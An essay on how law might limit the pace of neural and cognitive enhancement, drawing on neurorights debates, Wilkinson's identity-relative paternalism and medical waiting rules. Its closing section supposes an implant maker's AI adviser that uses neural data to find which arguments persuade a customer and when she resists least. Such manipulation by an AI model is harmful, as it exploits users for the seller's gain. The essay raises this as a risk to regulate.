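U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), known as the MIND Act, would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to report on how companies handle neural data and what further regulation is needed. Three Democratic senators introduced it on 29 September 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 2925 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in committee in June 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by the end of the session in January 2027. Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* (2025) notes that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana already regulate the collection, use and disclosure of neural data, but these privacy laws do not limit how quickly a clinic could transform a customer.

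### Whether new rights would help

Bublitz thinks campaigners should stop lobbying for new neurorights. He argues that human rights are powerful because they are few, and that each doubtful addition devalues the rest. They also restrict what democratic majorities may decide, so anyone proposing a new one should first show that existing law fails. He thinks the Neurorights Initiative skipped this step when it claimed that a declaration written in 1948 could not deal with technology its drafters never imagined. Lawmakers write human rights in general terms so that courts can apply them to unforeseen cases. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on biomedicine, already protects the "identity of all human beings".

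He also finds the right to personal identity too vague to create identifiable duties, because "identity" might mean being the same individual over time, having a certain character or belonging to a group. In the UOC interview *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, he still called the idea misguided.

Ienca and Andorno had already given one answer to the claim that existing rights are enough. They argue that existing personality rights protect people when they express their thoughts and act on them, whereas brain stimulation can alter the thoughts themselves. Bublitz's complaint about missing scholarship fits the campaign better than the wider idea, which *On Neurorights* traces to legal work on "cognitive liberty" in the early 2000s. More recently, Zhukoff (2026), in *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, replies to critics who call the amendment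 rushed and underdeveloped. She suggests they overlook that it can also help a small country defend its people's minds against foreign technology. She does not claim that its drafters intended this, and she warns that governments could use the same argument to justify controlling their own citizens' minds.

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Ienca, Andorno and Bublitz all co-wrote *Minding Rights* (Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues, 2023), which maps the ethical and legal foundations of neurorights. *Human rights law* takes a middle position, calling the existing framework "incomplete but flexible" in its subtitle.

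Neither existing rights nor new ones would help much in limiting the pace. A judge could interpret either kind as protecting identity, but could hardly derive from it how many value edits a clinic may perform in a year. A speed limit would need the kind of detailed regulation Bublitz prefers, which starts from concrete problems.

### Harming the person you become

A law limiting the changes people choose for themselves would face an objection from John Stuart Mill, who argued in the nineteenth century that society may restrict a competent adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, Wilkinson (2023) uses Parfit's account of identity to weaken this protection. He argues that harming a later self is more like harming somebody else if that self is only weakly connected to the person who makes the choice.

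Dominic Wilkinson gives the example of John, who in his twenties read a novel about a man who makes decisions by rolling dice, and began doing the same. Because of a dice roll, he signed an advance directive refusing resuscitation. He soon gave up the habit but never looked at the directive again, and at 50 he collapses at a party. If John's husband rolled a die and told the other guests not to call an ambulance, they should ignore him. Wilkinson thinks there is a similar case for ignoring the young John, who has little in common with the 50-year-old. He contrasts John with James, who refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes it contains a microchip. James is likely to suffer for his decision soon, while he is still closely connected to the man who made it, so the case for overruling him is weaker.

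On Wilkinson's account, the moral reasons against causing harm stay the same as the connection weakens, while the self-interested reasons that normally compete with them get weaker. Strong moral reasons can then outweigh the person's weakened self-interest.

The view permits protecting a patient's future self only in ways that would be justified to protect another person. Nobody may force a man to give part of his liver to his dying brother, so doctors may not force surgery on a patient to protect the person she will become. But doctors may refuse an operation that would injure a third party, and Wilkinson thinks they might also decline a treatment that would harm a future self. A clinic could follow this reasoning to refuse a risky enhancement, since refusing does not force a procedure on anyone.

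This view matters more when change is fast. John took decades to become so different from his younger self, but a radical enhancement might change a woman as much within a month. A debt that came due or a side effect that appeared the following year could then count as harm to someone who was almost another person.

It would still miss many of the changes that worry people. If the enhanced woman is healthy and happy with her life, nobody has harmed her, however little of the original woman is left. Wilkinson also accepts the paradox that his view is more permissive of a choice that will soon kill the chooser than of one that leaves a damaged survivor, because in the first case no distant later self exists to suffer. By that reasoning, a regulator would find it harder to forbid an upload that kills the customer than one that leaves her confused.

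Mill's two main arguments for liberty both apply here. He thought that people develop by making their own choices and usually know their own interests better than officials do. Wilkinson replies that nobody learns from a fatal mistake, and that people can also be wrong about their later selves. The reply is convincing in James's case, because doctors know a great deal about vaccines, but less so for radical enhancement, because no official knows what that life is like either.

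Critics have also asked about living kidney donors. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger leaves her later self with only one, and the law would not let her take a kidney from anyone else. Identity-relative paternalism therefore seems to imply that she should not be allowed to donate.

Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, goes further and argues that the view can forbid every available option. For example, an oboist with a fatal illness is losing her hearing and the use of her hands. A drug would let her play for longer but shorten her life by some months. If she takes it, she may later wish she had spent more time with her family. If she refuses it, she may find her last months empty without music. In either case, the later self who regrets the choice has different priorities from the woman who made it, so on this view there is a reason to prevent both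 choices. Wilkinson could reply that doctors should compare how likely and how serious the two harms are, but Schantz doubts that anyone can predict changes of value well enough to do so.

The same difficulty arises with enhancement, because a woman may also regret having stayed as she was. A waiting period is therefore easier to defend than a ban. It postpones her choice and leaves both options open, unless illness or age rules one out in the meantime.

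### Where medicine already makes people wait

England and Wales have one of the strictest rules for brain surgery. Section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983 covers operations that destroy brain tissue, or stop it functioning, to treat a mental disorder. An independent doctor and two people who are not doctors must certify that the patient understands the treatment and has consented to it. The doctor must also consult others involved in the patient's care and certify that the operation is appropriate, and can therefore block an operation that a competent adult wants.

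The rule's effect is hard to judge. Surgeons now perform very few of these operations, but that is not evidence that the second opinion prevents mistakes, because psychosurgery had been declining since drugs for psychosis became available in the 1950s. The section also applies only to treatment for mental disorder, so it would not cover a healthy person who wanted surgery to become a better mathematician.

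Cosmetic surgery is a closer comparison because the patients are usually healthy. The Royal College of Surgeons of England asks surgeons to take consent in two stages at least two weeks apart. France requires fifteen days between the written quotation and the operation, and Australia's medical board requires at least seven days for adults. There is little good evidence on whether these delays reduce regret. Cancellation rates would be hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean patients had already thought carefully or that two weeks was too short to change anyone's mind.

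The US rule on sterilisation shows the drawbacks of waiting more clearly. In the late 1970s, after reports that doctors had sterilised poor women without proper consent, the federal government imposed a 30-day wait on most sterilisations it pays for. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has called for changes to the rule because it also stops women who are certain. A woman who signs the form too late in pregnancy may leave hospital without the operation she asked for. The wait does not apply to women with private insurance, so the rule that protects poor women from pressure also gives them less control than privately insured women have.

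Britain uses an independent interview for living kidney donors, who are also healthy volunteers. Before the donation, an assessor trained by the Human Tissue Authority, the regulator, meets the donor and checks for pressure or payment.

All these rules deal with the time or advice before a single operation. None limits the total change from a series of operations, which is the main difficulty with gradual enhancement.

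### A pacing rule, as an illustration

The rule below is an illustration, not a proposal from any government or scholar, and its numbers are invented. It combines the medical precedents with safeguards against drift and biased approval.

1. No step may change more than 5% of a person's values, replace more than 5% of her brain or raise an ability by more than 20%.
2. She must keep at least 80% of the values she had at a fixed baseline, which an assessor records before the first step.
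3. At least six months must pass between steps.
4. The provider must be able to reverse each step until the next one, and may not withdraw an enhancement against her wishes.
5. An adviser whom the provider does not employ or pay must review each step with her.
6. Before the first step, she writes an advance directive that lists losses she would regard as reasons to stop. If one of them occurs, the programme pauses for a year.

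The cap on each step limits the damage from one mistake. Comparison with the baseline catches slow drift, like the drift that took Gandhi from pacifism to murder in steps he approved of. The directive causes a pause rather than a permanent stop, so the woman's earlier self does not get the kind of power the Russian nobleman wanted. The directive should also expire. Wilkinson suggests that an advance directive could lose its binding force if the patient does not review it within a set period, and doctors would then treat it as evidence of what she once wanted.

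The ban on withdrawal is meant to protect people like the woman with epilepsy who lost her implant when its maker ran out of money. *Consent in flux* reports Cassinadri and Ienca's argument that removing a brain-computer interface against the user's will can itself violate her psychological continuity, so reversibility protects her only if she decides whether the device is removed.

The table applies the caps, the wait and the reversal requirement to three programmes. In the first, a clinic could raise the woman's mathematical ability sixfold in an afternoon. The second replaces her brain with perfect chips, and the third changes 5% of her values with each edit.

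| Requirement | Sixfold gain in ability | Gradual upload | Small value edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each step | Needs 10 steps | Needs 20 steps | Allows each edit |
| 80% of original values | Can stop her if she changes her mind about enough things | Never applies, because her values stay the same | Stops the fifth edit |
| Six months between steps | Takes 4.5 years | Takes 9.5 years | Four edits take 18 months |
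| Reversal | Possible, but she will remember what she could do | Impossible once surgeons remove the neurons | Possible, but she may no longer want it |

The gain in ability is the most awkward case for the baseline. Suppose that after the third step she reasons her way out of her religion and her politics. Nobody has edited her values, but she may have fallen below 80%, and the rule would then block her next step because better reasoning had changed her views. Regulators could exempt changes that come from reasoning, but they would then have to decide whether she left her church because of an argument or because the implant made her less patient with ritual.

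Applying the rule to the upload means taking a side on personal identity. The rule allows the clinic to replace her entire brain, provided it takes nine and a half years. If a person is her brain, she will die over the course of the twenty permitted steps. Regulators could add a requirement to keep 80% of the original tissue, which would stop the upload after the fourth step, but anyone who accepts a psychological theory of identity would see this as a pointless ban on a safe procedure. Turner and Schneider's metaphysical humility suggests telling customers about the dispute instead of settling it for them.

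The slow schedule also creates a danger, because a woman who stopped halfway would depend on the provider for half of her brain, perhaps for decades. She would need an insurer or a public body to guarantee that someone would maintain the chips if the provider failed.

The rule works best on small value edits, because comparing her values with the baseline reveals accumulated change that a limit on each step would miss. But the comparison also counts ordinary change. If the woman's values shift by 1% a year without any edits, about 90% of the baseline will remain after ten years, and she will have room for only two edits instead of four. Recording a new baseline every ten years would give her more room, but the rule would then limit only the pace of change and not the total.

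### Measuring a person

All these percentages assume that an assessor can measure a mind. Intelligence tests can't show by what percentage an ability has changed, because they only rank people against one another. Someone with an IQ of 120 is not 20% cleverer than someone with an IQ of 100, and the tests cannot rank a woman who is beyond everyone in the comparison group. Regulators could test something more concrete, such as how many numbers she can hold in mind, but a clinic could then improve abilities the test doesn't measure.

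Tests of values would also be imprecise. Suppose a test result is typically off by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation). After four edits, the woman keeps about 81% of her values and should pass, but she would fail about three times in ten. After five edits, she keeps 77% and should fail, but she would pass about one time in five. If the clinic could retest her until she passed, three attempts would raise her chance of passing to almost half. A regulator would have to limit retests and would probably do better to treat a result near 80% as a reason for closer review than as a pass or fail.

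A fixed baseline also creates a privacy problem. To compare the woman with her original self in twenty years, somebody has to keep a detailed record of what she values and perhaps of how her brain works. Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete data that revealed much less. Hackers, insurers and governments would want access to a public registry, and if the provider kept the record, it could use it to work out how to persuade her. She could hold the only copy herself, sealed so that assessors could detect tampering, but if she lost it, they would have no baseline to compare her with.

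The limit on each step and the six-month wait would be useless against an AI coach that talks to her every day, because its influence doesn't come in countable steps as surgery and implants do. Only the baseline would apply, and she would have to agree to tests of her values even though she had never thought of the coach as an enhancement.

### Pressure to go faster

People may rush into enhancement even if they would all prefer that everyone waited. Two colleagues, for example, might each rate their lives at 10 if neither rushed. If only one rushes, she gets the promotion and rates her life at 12, while the other falls to 6. If both rush, neither gets ahead and both fall to 8. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so they both end up at 8 instead of 10.

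A legal limit on both women would give each the result she prefers. Mill himself described a similar case in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), where he imagined workers who would all benefit from a nine-hour day but could not get it unless the law held everyone to it. He did not recommend that particular law, but his argument answers the objection from liberty better than Wilkinson's does, because it appeals to what the women themselves want. It does not answer that objection for someone who would want to change quickly even if nobody else did.

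UNESCO's ban on indirect pressure has the same aim but would be difficult to enforce. Even if a government forbids employers to demand implants, it can hardly stop them from promoting whoever does the best work, which could still pressure employees to get implants.

States face similar incentives and have no common authority above them. Ienca and Andorno describe American research into brain stimulation that could suppress or enhance particular processes in soldiers. A government that feared a rival's enhanced officers or scientists would be reluctant to make its own people wait six months between steps. Inspectors could check clinics and count implants more easily than they could measure people's abilities, so a treaty would probably have to regulate the equipment. Smaller countries would have less influence. Chile, as Zhukoff says, buys neurotechnology but does not produce it, so it could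 refuse to import a product but could not slow down the companies that make it.

Customers could also travel to avoid the limits. If a foreign clinic offered all ten steps in a week, the woman's own government could count them against her limits when she came home and refuse her any further steps. It could not reasonably deny her medical care, and if hospitals had to report her, she might hide the operation from doctors who needed to know about it. Bublitz thinks the wide disagreement about enhancement is a good reason to let countries experiment with different rules. This could show which waiting periods help people, but it would also ensure that impatient customers could find a country with looser rules.

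Travel would mainly help people who could afford it, and they would also find it easier to take time off for repeated reviews. A public fund could pay for the reviews, but money would not stop a speed limit from favoring people who start early. If everyone may raise an ability by 20% every six months, a woman who starts two years before her colleague will be about twice as capable when he begins. If both proceed at the maximum pace, he will never close the gap. A limit on the total gain would let him catch up eventually. Allowing latecomers to take faster steps would too, but it would expose them to greater risk.

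The Neurorights Initiative also asks for a right to equal access to mental augmentation. Bublitz points out that this could mean either giving people access or only ensuring that any access is equal. A government could meet the second requirement by denying access to everyone.

### When the seller is also the adviser

AI companies could most easily undermine the rule through the adviser. Suppose the company that made the woman's implant also runs the AI she consults about the next step. The AI may have more information about her brain than any doctor and may make the best available forecasts, but the company earns money only if she goes ahead. Asking whether she was satisfied would not reveal a bias, since Claude's users tended to approve of potentially distorting conversations.

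An implant would make persuasion even easier if it read her brain activity while the AI talked to her, because the system could learn which arguments persuaded her and when she was least likely to resist. Inside Privacy reports that UNESCO's recommendation asks states to prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in systems that recommend products, and to restrict its use for nudging people towards particular choices. A pacing rule could go further and bar the provider from using neural data at all to sell her the next step.

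Using a separate company might not be enough to make the adviser independent of the seller. Two AI advisers sold under different brands might run on the same model and share its biases, and a human adviser might have only the provider's forecasts to go on. Regulators could require providers to publish results for all their customers, including those who stopped or reversed a change, so that advisers could check the forecasts. They could also follow section 57 and include people from outside the profession among the advisers, such as someone who has refused the enhancement and someone who has lived with it for years.

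An independent adviser can be biased too, in favour of delay. If she approves a step that goes badly, the harm will be obvious, but hardly anyone will notice the good years a patient lost because she refused. A fair version of the rule would therefore give her a deadline, make her explain any refusal in writing and let the patient appeal to a different adviser.
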